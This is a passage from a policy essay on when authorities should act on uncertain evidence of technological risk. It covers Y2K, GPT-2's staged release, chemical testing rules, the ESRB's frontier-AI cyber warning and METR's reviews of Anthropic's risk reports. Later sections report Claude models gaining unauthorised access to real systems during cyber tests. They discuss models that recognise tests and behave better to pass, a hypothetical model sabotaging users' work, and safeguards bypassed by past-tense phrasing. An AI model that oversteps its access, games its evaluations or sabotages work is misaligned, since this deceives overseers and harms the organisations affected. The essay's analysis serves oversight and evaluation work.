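The evidence therefore has to come from the unprepared countries, and several of them, including Russia, had little trouble. The economist John Quiggin (2005) used such evidence to argue that most of the money spent on the repair programmes was wasted, though he accepted that the work had prevented some relatively minor problems. He thought "fix on failure", or repairing most systems only when they broke, would have cost less.

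Early evidence also suggested that the Y2K risk was overstated. Some systems had to handle dates in 2000 well before New Year, and Quiggin, in *Y2K*, recalls that the research firm Gartner forecast that about 30% of failures would occur before 2000. Few serious failures did, and officials could have used that result in 1999 to cut spending on less important systems.

The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) defends the repairs, pointing out that the less prepared countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with breakdowns. They may also have benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, says The Gambia did have major problems, but a single newspaper-style column is weak evidence.

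The fault in the software was real, so the year 2000 problem was not a false alarm in Hansen and Tickner's sense. Quiggin makes a good case that $300 billion was too much to spend on it, at least for systems that people could safely repair after a failure. His case is weaker for power grids and hospitals, where waiting for a failure could have killed people.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Critics of AI warnings often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. The company released a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

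Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and said that withholding the model made it harder for others to study. OpenAI described the staged release as an experiment. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full model and estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. When OpenAI published the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

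OpenAI ended its precaution with GPT-2 after nine months, so people could see what happened without it, which was impossible with the Y2K repairs. No obvious wave of harm followed, which is fairly good evidence that GPT-2 itself posed little danger. But the underlying concern wasn't necessarily baseless, because people have since used more capable models for spam, fraud and propaganda.

The direct harm was also small, since researchers had to wait nine months for the full model but could use smaller versions in the meantime. The damage to the credibility of later warnings may have been greater, though it is hard to measure. OpenAI had not said how likely serious misuse was or when it expected it, so nobody had a precise forecast to check.

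### Data for a real error rate

Measuring an error rate would require a list of every case an authority considered, including those it rejected. Before anyone knew the outcome, the authority would have to record the feared harm, its estimated probability and a date for reviewing the evidence. Independent reviewers would later decide which dangers had been real and report undecided cases separately.

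Suppose an authority considered 200 technologies and listed 50 of them as systemic risks, of which 20 proved harmless. Of the 150 it did not list, 15 later caused serious harm. Then 40% of its listings were false alarms, and it missed a third of the 45 real dangers. Someone who studied only the listings could work out the share of false alarms but not the share of dangers missed.

Reviewers could also check whether an authority's probabilities were accurate. If it gave each of 100 technologies a 10% chance of being dangerous, about ten should turn out to be dangerous. If 40 were, the authority had underestimated the danger, even though most of its alarms would still have been false. Where a listing might have prevented the harm, reviewers would need to compare similar places that acted with those that did not, or places that acted at different times.

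Some of the data needed to study these errors is already public. IARC publishes its evaluations, including those of agents it cannot classify, and sometimes revises them, as it did in 1999 when it moved saccharin from "possibly carcinogenic" to "not classifiable". WHO publishes statements from its emergency committee meetings whether or not they lead to a declaration. Researchers could use these records to estimate how often each body changes its conclusions, but they would need separate studies to measure the consequences of its mistakes.

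## Whether better evidence arrives in time without a designation

People who distrust an early alarm usually want to wait for better evidence. Whether to wait depends on how soon that evidence would come and how much harder the technology would be to control by then. Sometimes the evidence comes in time. By 1999 the shortage of early failures already suggested that the year 2000 problem was smaller than forecast. With asbestos the wait lasted decades, and much of the new evidence came from workers who had fallen ill.

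### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University in Britain, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what needs changing. Once the technology is in wide use, the effects are easier to see, but companies have invested in it and customers depend on it. For example, by the time US regulators limited lead in petrol in the 1970s, refineries and car engines had come to rely on it.

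Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem, advised decision makers to look for mistakes early and to prefer options they could easily reverse. A designation that requires only testing fits that advice better than a ban.

Governments lose control of some technologies much faster than others. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it at any time, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Governments may therefore be able to act easily on a downloadable model only until the day it is released.

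### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

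The evidence is slow partly because of what they call the "evaluation gap", the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how it performs in use. They trace the gap to three weaknesses in testing. Some tests don't measure what they are meant to. For instance, a model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Good scores also don't guarantee good behaviour in use. In one experiment, models that researchers had trained to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, yet scored about as well on standard tests. Finally, testers can't foresee everything users will try, and some safeguards failed when a user merely put a harmful request in the past tense.

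The gap between test results and real use can produce false alarms as well as missed warnings. Bengio and colleagues note that test results often overstate how useful a model is in practice, and this may be as true for criminals as for office workers. Watching real use would correct both errors, but only after release.

Time alone won't close the other gap they describe, between what developers know and what outsiders know. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how their unreleased models perform, and they keep much of this private. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Downloadable models let independent researchers study fairly capable systems without anyone's permission, so some evidence will arrive without a legal duty to produce it. Researchers will learn less this way about the most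 advanced models, which companies may be using internally before anyone outside has seen them.

### Evidence as the first aim of regulation

The argument over how to respond became heated in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from the bill's critics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and said California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence.

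Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell don't object to evidence, but they replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government that demands a lot of it before acting may never get it, because the companies it would regulate produce or control so much of the evidence.

They give several reasons to expect the existing evidence to be skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without explaining publicly what caused it. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and it has been easier to stop a model from insulting a group of people than to detect subtler prejudice in how it describes them. Past successes are weak evidence against a failure that has never happened before, as NASA found when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on its tenth flight. And the industry pays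 for much of the research. Most computer science academics in one sample had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

Casper and colleagues add that firms have a reason not to investigate their own products. An engineer's email about a possible defect can lose a company a lawsuit, so lawyers advise clients to be careful about putting such things in writing. If the law doesn't require a company to record a danger, its safest course may be not to record it, in which case even a long wait produces little knowledge.

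They also compare today's calls for more research with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is a reason to be wary of the motives behind such calls, but it doesn't show whether the evidence on a particular AI risk is strong.

Their proposal is more useful. They separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding is a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" reason to postpone substantive rules. But they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because a government would use those rules to improve its understanding.

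They list 15 such measures. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, allow outside assessments, monitor use after release and report serious incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States each had only one, a government institute for studying AI.

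None of these measures requires anyone to decide that a particular model is dangerous, but someone still has to decide which developers they cover. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds for cost or computing power, arguing that a company covered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork, a downside they call "practically negligible". That is plausible for registration, but outside testing and continuous monitoring could be expensive for a small developer. Their stronger point is that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what these measures require.

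### Policy that follows evidence and produces it

Casper and colleagues were responding partly to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). Its 17 signatories, including Arvind Narayanan, wanted any "highly committal policy" to meet a "high evidentiary standard", because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also asked for more transparency, early-warning tests, reporting of harm after release, and a plan agreed in advance for how to respond to possible findings. People who disagree about the future could still agree on such a plan.

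By 2025 the group put more weight on producing evidence. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, presented proposals for governments to help scientists reach a consensus and speed up research, so that a lack of evidence would not keep governments from acting. The group wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about safety, and monitor the effects of AI in use. It also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because trying to break a model's safeguards can violate a company's terms of service even when the purpose is to find flaws.

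Several of the same people worked on a report that Newsom commissioned around the time of his veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, as well as observed harm. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

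One comparison by Bommasani and colleagues shows how evidence can exist for years without reaching the public. From the late 1970s, ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming, and between 63% and 83% of their projections proved accurate, but the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. More time did not close this gap, and Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment would have helped. They call their approach to AI "trust but verify", meaning that developers disclose what they know and outsiders check it.

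Major developers could disclose much more. In a 2024 transparency index that the report cites, they averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. The report recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents, similar to those in other industries, because tests before release will miss some problems. California adopted part of this approach in SB 53, which requires developers to be transparent about their safety plans and to report incidents. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say what such laws had achieved.

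### How far apart the two sides are

The proposals conflict less than the titles suggest. Both groups want disclosure, outside testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers or independent researchers, and both would start these measures before anyone had proved serious harm. Neither argues for banning advanced models on today's evidence.

They disagree more about what to do while the evidence is still coming in. The 2024 statement from Bommasani and colleagues sets a high standard for costly measures, and the California report recommends that officials focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so opponents can delay action indefinitely by demanding them. Under the error-cost rule, the standard should depend on what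 a measure costs and how much harm it could prevent, so neither position is right for every measure.

Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 statement had business affiliations that it did not disclose. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute the statement's argument. The group listed such ties with its 2025 proposals, which would make companies reveal more.

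The 2024 statement objected that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in current laws. Casper and colleagues would use them anyway until governments can evaluate models well. The disagreement matters less if crossing a threshold only triggers a duty to report.

### Two ways to get data on chemicals

Chemical regulators have tried both approaches on a large scale. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the work on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To require tests of a chemical, EPA had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people were exposed, and then issue a formal rule. A finding of possible risk was hard to make without test data. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a 2009 review by the audit agency of the US Congress, noted that companies introduced about 700 new chemicals a year, had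 no duty to test their toxicity, and generally didn't test them voluntarily.

Fourteen years after the Act passed, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals. By 2006, according to GAO, EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. A voluntary programme did better. It sought data on about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts, but for more than 200 of them the industry would not commit to supplying any. In 2013 GAO reported that a testing rule could take three to five years to complete and the tests another two to two and a half, so an official who suspected a chemical could wait more than seven years for the results.

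Under the US Congress' *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016), EPA no longer has to find a risk before demanding data it needs for a risk evaluation. It can also use orders and consent agreements, which are quicker than rules, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

EPA has used the new power sparingly. Its *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* contains 15 chemicals, at least nine of them under the provision that requires no finding of risk. The list shows completed studies for only two, though it may be out of date and leaves out tests that EPA obtained in other ways. For one of the two, a pigment used in car paint, EPA's 2018 draft evaluation had found no unreasonable risk. A test order in 2020 produced new data on solubility and workplace exposure, which led EPA to conclude in January 2021, less than a year after the order, that most uses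 did present an unreasonable risk.

Orders can still fail in court. In 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to test the long-term toxicity of a solvent, and a trade group sued. The D.C. Circuit (2024) set the order aside because EPA had not backed its need for the test with substantial evidence. The regulator no longer has to show danger first, but it must still show why existing information is not enough. It also needs staff to use the data it receives, and GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had missed most of its deadlines since the reform.

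The EU requires data on chemicals without first designating them as dangerous. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and submit data before selling it, even if nobody suspects it is harmful. The amount of data required rises with the tonnage. Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* reports nearly 90,000 registrations by the final deadline for existing chemicals in May 2018. Several companies often register the same chemical, so these covered about 21,000 substances, around a hundred times as many as EPA had required tests for by 2006.

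Many of the dossiers were poor. In an early German screening, BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, only one dossier met the requirements for every property examined. Companies often submitted data on similar chemicals or argued that a test was unnecessary, which the law sometimes allows, and the reviewers could not reach a firm conclusion on 42% of the dossiers. A more detailed study for Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2020), found an average of 45% of the entries compliant and 24% non-compliant, with the rest unclear. According to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), about 91% of the dossiers the European Chemicals Agency evaluated in 2016 lacked important information, but the agency picks out dossiers it already suspects, so that figure doesn't represent dossiers in general.

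The quality has since improved, according to a European Commission summary of the agency's latest five-year review, though many substances still await a full evaluation. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) adds that companies are still slow to update their files. Long grace periods can also mean that the rule produces little data. Britain copied REACH when it left the EU but gave companies extra time to supply the data. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* reports that most dossiers submitted by the end of that year contained little data.

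In the United States, a regulator that needed evidence before it could demand more obtained very little, which supports Casper and colleagues. The European record supports the California report's case for verification, because companies that must submit data will submit something, and the regulator then has to check whether it is any good.

### When forcing a test is worth it

A small calculation shows when an authority should use a listing to get evidence. Suppose a new product has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, it does 50 units of harm a year until the authority restricts it. A restriction stops all of the harm but costs 15 units a year in lost benefits, whether or not the product is dangerous. The authority is planning for ten years and has three options:

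- It can wait for independent researchers, who will settle the question in six years.
- It can list the product, which obliges the maker to run tests that settle the question in one year. The tests and lost sales cost 10 units in total, and the authority removes the product from the list if it proves safe.
- It can restrict the product now and lift the restriction after six years if the researchers find it safe.

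Whichever it chooses, it restricts a product that proves dangerous for the rest of the ten years.

| Option | Cost if safe (80%) | Cost if dangerous (20%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 × 50 + 4 × 15 = 360 | 72 |
| List and test | 10 | 10 + 50 + 9 × 15 = 195 | 47 |
| Restrict now | 6 × 15 = 90 | 10 × 15 = 150 | 102 |

Listing costs the least of the options. The evidence is too weak to justify a restriction, which would cost 15 units a year and prevent an average of 10 units of harm. Even restricting the product only during the year of testing would raise the average cost from 47 to 52. But the evidence is strong enough to justify finding out sooner whether the product is dangerous. Learning this a year earlier saves 35 units if it is, or 7 on average. Listing brings the answer forward by five years, so it saves an average of 35 units at a cost of 10.

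Suppose the independent researchers need two years instead of six, and nothing else changes. Waiting then costs 220 if the product is dangerous, or 44 on average. Restricting now still costs 54 and listing costs 47, so waiting is the best option. Listing would gain only one year, which is worth 7, less than the 10 that listing costs. An authority that wants to force testing should therefore find out what evidence is already on the way.

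Prompt withdrawal matters, as it does with WHO's emergencies. If officials in the original example left a harmless product on the list for the remaining nine years, even a cost of 3.5 units a year would cancel the listing's whole advantage over waiting.

The example assumes that the tests are accurate, which the evaluation gap makes doubtful for AI. Suppose they miss half of the dangerous products. If independent researchers keep studying the products and find the mistakes in the sixth year, listing costs an average of 64.5, which is still better than waiting. But if everyone takes a pass as proof of safety and the research stops, the missed products do harm for all ten years. The average cost then rises to 78.5, and waiting would have been better.

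## What evidence has supported early action on frontier AI

A safety test can leave people worse off if it clears a dangerous product and everyone then stops checking for dangers. Several bodies have already had to decide how far to trust today's tests of frontier AI. Since May 2025, a European oversight board, two AI developers and the US government have all acted before the harm they feared had occurred.

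### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) requires it to issue a warning when it identifies a significant systemic risk, but gives no numerical test for significance. The ESRB can also issue a recommendation, whose recipients must act on it or explain why they have not. In June 2026 it chose the milder option, a warning. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) covers any advanced general-purpose model "capable of materially affecting" cyber operations. It names no models and, unlike the EU's AI Act, sets no compute threshold.

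The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB based its warning on what new AI models could do, and cited no AI-driven attack that had destabilized the financial system.

That spring Anthropic and OpenAI had reported that their newest models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Both companies kept the models from the general public but gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own systems. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the global financial system, at the request of the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also Governor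 of the Bank of England.

The firmest evidence in the ESRB's companion report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to compromise, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about 11 steps (34%) on average, while the latest models could complete all 32 on the same budget.

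The rest of the ESRB's argument has less direct support:

| Step in the argument | What the ESRB relies on | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models can carry out a long attack on a network | AISI's simulation | Measurement |
| Models can find unknown flaws in major software | Mostly reports on models that few outsiders can use | Report |
| Criminals or hostile states will get such models | Leaks, theft, independent development or open release | Forecast |
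| Attackers will gain more than defenders at first | Banks must test repairs, and depend on old systems and outside suppliers | Reasoning |
| Damage will spread through the financial system | Many firms share the same software and suppliers | Reasoning |

The warning is worded more firmly than its companion report. The report says the models "are reported to be" highly capable, and a footnote says that data on their real-world use are limited. Another footnote says that "fully automated" does not mean a model carries out the entire attack alone, since it may be one part of a larger automated system. The warning omits these qualifications and states that models can execute full-scale attacks autonomously. A bank director who read only the warning would think the evidence was stronger than the ESRB's own analysts did.

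### From a cyberattack to a financial crisis

Banks have long relied on having time to fix software flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software maker privately and allows about 90 days for a patch to fix it. Even after a flaw became public, attackers used to need days or weeks to build a working attack. The ESRB reports that AI models can now do this in minutes or hours. They can also work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, so publishing a patch endangers every bank that has not yet installed it.

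A bank could respond by installing patches immediately, but a faulty patch can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, at an estimated cost of more than $5 billion to the 500 largest US companies. If models uncover hundreds of serious flaws at once, banks will have to choose between skipping tests of the patches and leaving some flaws unpatched.

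The problem becomes systemic if it affects many firms at once. Banks use much of the same software and the same cloud companies, and there is often no substitute for a payment or settlement system that fails. Customers who see repeated outages may move their money, which can weaken even a bank that no one has attacked. In the ESRB's three scenarios, criminals erode trust in smaller institutions, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks and central banks, or a hostile state disrupts payments and settlement across Europe. The ESRB does not estimate how likely any of these is, and in the espionage scenario the financial system keeps working.

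An invented example shows how much the case for a warning depends on steps nobody has measured. Suppose experts put the chance that a model can break into well-defended financial systems at 95%, and the chance that a hostile group obtains such a model within a year at 50%. They think the group would then have a 10% chance of breaching several shared systems before anyone repaired them, and that such a breach would have a 20% chance of causing a crisis. Multiplying the four gives a probability of just under 1% for a crisis of this kind. If the preparations that a warning prompts cost €200 million and would prevent €50 billion of losses in a crisis, the threshold under the error-cost rule is 0.4%, so the warning is worth issuing.

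Before AISI's test, the experts might have put the first chance at 50%. The result would then have been 0.5%, which is still enough to justify a warning. If each of the other three chances were halved instead, the result would fall to about 0.12% and the warning would not be worthwhile. The ESRB cannot learn from a simulated attack on a network whether those three chances are that low.

### What the banks had to do

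The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, acted on the warning by asking them to assess the new threat and submit an action plan by 31 October 2026. Its letter of 7 July called for "immediate and proactive measures" (ECB, 2026). Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reported that the plans were to prioritise faster patching, better detection of intruders and closer checks on suppliers. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to the following February.

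These demands are modest, and most of the work would also protect a bank against ordinary criminals, so a false alarm would waste little effort. If frontier AI turned out to help attackers very little, the banks would still have fewer unpatched systems.

Later evidence supported the ESRB's view of the banks' defences. In November, Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's regular review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and given nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. That finding doesn't depend on any forecast about AI, but it also doesn't show how much AI adds to the danger. The ECB then began reviewing banks' plans, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). In early December, Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that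 there were calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

The warning has no expiry date, but the ESRB has promised to reassess the danger every quarter. It expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. If that happens, it could lower the rating at a quarterly review, though it has not said what evidence would persuade it to do so.

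### When developers cannot rule out a danger

Two AI developers acted on incomplete evidence a year before the ESRB did. They were applying their own policies to their own products, so their actions were not designations in the strict sense.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards in its safety policy. The policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced that it had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that Opus 4 had the ability.

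Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Graders marked written plans, however, and a person who can write a better plan may still fail in a laboratory.

ASL-3 tightened protection against theft of the model and added filters that blocked conversations about such weapons. Ordinary customers could still use the model for almost everything else. A needless classification would therefore do far less harm than needlessly keeping Opus 4 off the market, so weaker evidence could justify it.

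OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution. It trained the system to refuse more requests, monitored conversations constantly and acted against accounts that broke its rules.

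Both companies had reversed the burden of proof, much as Sweden's 1973 chemicals law did. Once a model came close to the threshold, they treated a lack of good evidence as a reason for safeguards. The weakness of such a rule is that nobody can completely rule out a danger, which is Manson's objection to acting on mere possibility. The companies also had test results that were rising towards the level they feared, which kept the rule from applying to every chatbot. But "cannot rule out" is an incomplete threshold until a developer states how unlikely a danger must be to count as ruled out. A company that needed to be 99% sure would classify many more models than one that needed to be 80% sure.

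Nobody has since shown whether either model would have enabled an attack without its safeguards. As with the year 2000 repairs, a quiet period is weak evidence that the danger was small. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, during which the safeguards were preventing less harm than it had assumed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the disclosure led the company to revise its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still considered the risk low.

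### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. The threshold applies whether the company observes a dramatic acceleration or only expects one.

Most of the outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger, and Anthropic prepared a revision. In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and it called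 a figure above two "plausible". METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold to be crossed before the danger arrives.

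On the same day METR published a fuller study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the detailed figures:

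| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How much faster have benchmark scores risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How far does the answer depend on the method? | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| What if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, "substantially uncertain" |

No one can tell from these figures whether the true rate is above or below two. If Anthropic had waited until the whole confidence interval was above two, the central estimate would have had to reach about 2.5, assuming the interval kept its proportions. An authority that sets a threshold for something so hard to measure should decide beforehand whether the central estimate or the lower end of the interval has to cross it.

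On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Some outsiders thought the observed evidence was already sufficient. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the study and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

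Both accounts lead to the same classification, but one describes an observation and the other an expectation. METR can check the observation against the data. To check the expectation, outsiders would need Anthropic's forecast, with dates and probabilities, and METR's published assessment gives no forecasts for future models. There are still substantial reasons to expect more acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. But METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

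### Nineteen days of export controls

The US government took a stricter measure with less published evidence. According to an analysis Lawfare published in October, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The ESRB's companion report says Anthropic's explanation was that the government had ordered that only US nationals could use the models, and that the company suspended them for every customer to be sure of complying. The ESRB mentions no test result or incident that led to the order.

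A company has little chance of obtaining such evidence through the courts. Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control law from the usual rules on agency procedure and judicial review. MetLife could make FSOC defend its reasoning step by step, but Anthropic could not easily have made the Commerce Department do so. The dates alone also do not show why the models returned. Officials might have received new evidence, accepted new safeguards or decided that the order was too broad.

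Apart from any effect on Anthropic's revenue, the order effectively halted Project Glasswing, in which technology companies, banks and governments used Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in important software. The interruption may have mattered little if hostile groups had no comparable model in June, but if they did, they had nineteen days in which many defenders lacked one of their best tools. An authority that wants to restrict a technology used for both attack and defence has to count this second possibility in C, the cost of a needless measure.

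The ESRB took the episode as a sign that European banks cannot rely on access to American models, and it treats that dependence as one of the sources of systemic risk. The US government's precaution thus became part of the case for the ESRB's warning. The companion report, dated July, still described the models as unavailable.

### From a test to the real world

All these decisions relied to some degree on capability evaluations, which are controlled tests of what a model can do. These tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that takes over AISI's test network has the skills needed for that network. But a model that fails may also have them, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have held back.

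The International AI Safety Report noted that success in a test can exaggerate the danger. A simulated network does not reproduce all of a bank's defences, and a real attacker also has to avoid arrest. The ESRB's admission that it had little real-world data was therefore important.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so the incidents are weak evidence about what a model would knowingly do. They are much stronger evidence that skills shown in tests can work outside them. The four intrusions were far less serious than a financial crisis, but they show that unauthorised access to real systems is no longer a hypothetical harm.

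Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret than tests of skill, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document, lists among its limitations that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would sometimes sabotage its users' work. A harmless model always passes the test, and a harmful one that does not recognise it passes 20% of the time. How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how often harmful models recognise the test and behave well:

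| Harmful models recognise the test | Harmful models that pass | Chance of harm after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | About 2% |
| Half the time | 60% | About 6% |
| Always | 100% | 10%, the same as before the test |

Experts disagree about which row is closest to the truth. AISI and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in one set of tests and that newer models behaved better. The news site XenoSpectrum (2026) reports that they disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, which would be good news about the newer models. But the models may only have become better at recognising tests, in which case the results would be weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

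*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only its performance on those tests. An authority has much firmer evidence that a frontier model could help a criminal break into a bank than about what the model would do on its own.

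Tests also become less useful once models score near the maximum, because they can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. The August risk report acknowledged that the best task-based tests of AI research had reached this point, and METR gave a similar caution about Anthropic's benchmarks. A developer that promises to act when a score crosses a threshold needs a replacement test ready before the old one stops being informative.

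### Developers as judges of their own products

Developers run many of the tests, choose which results to publish and decide what follows from them. Their assurances that a model is safe deserve more suspicion than their warnings, since a company can usually sell more if people believe its model is safe. A warning gives customers reason to hesitate and regulators reason to intervene, so the company has some incentive to keep quiet, though it may also gain from a reputation for building powerful products, as critics suspected of OpenAI and GPT-2.

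Anthropic's search for the incidents described above shows that even an honest review can miss things. The company first searched about 141,000 test records and reported three incidents on 30 July. It found a fourth in August because it was assembling records for an outside group, METR, to review. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

Outside reviewers can test a developer's reasoning as well as its facts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR examined the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In October, its best guess was that the claim was correct for the models of July. But it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and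 training. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

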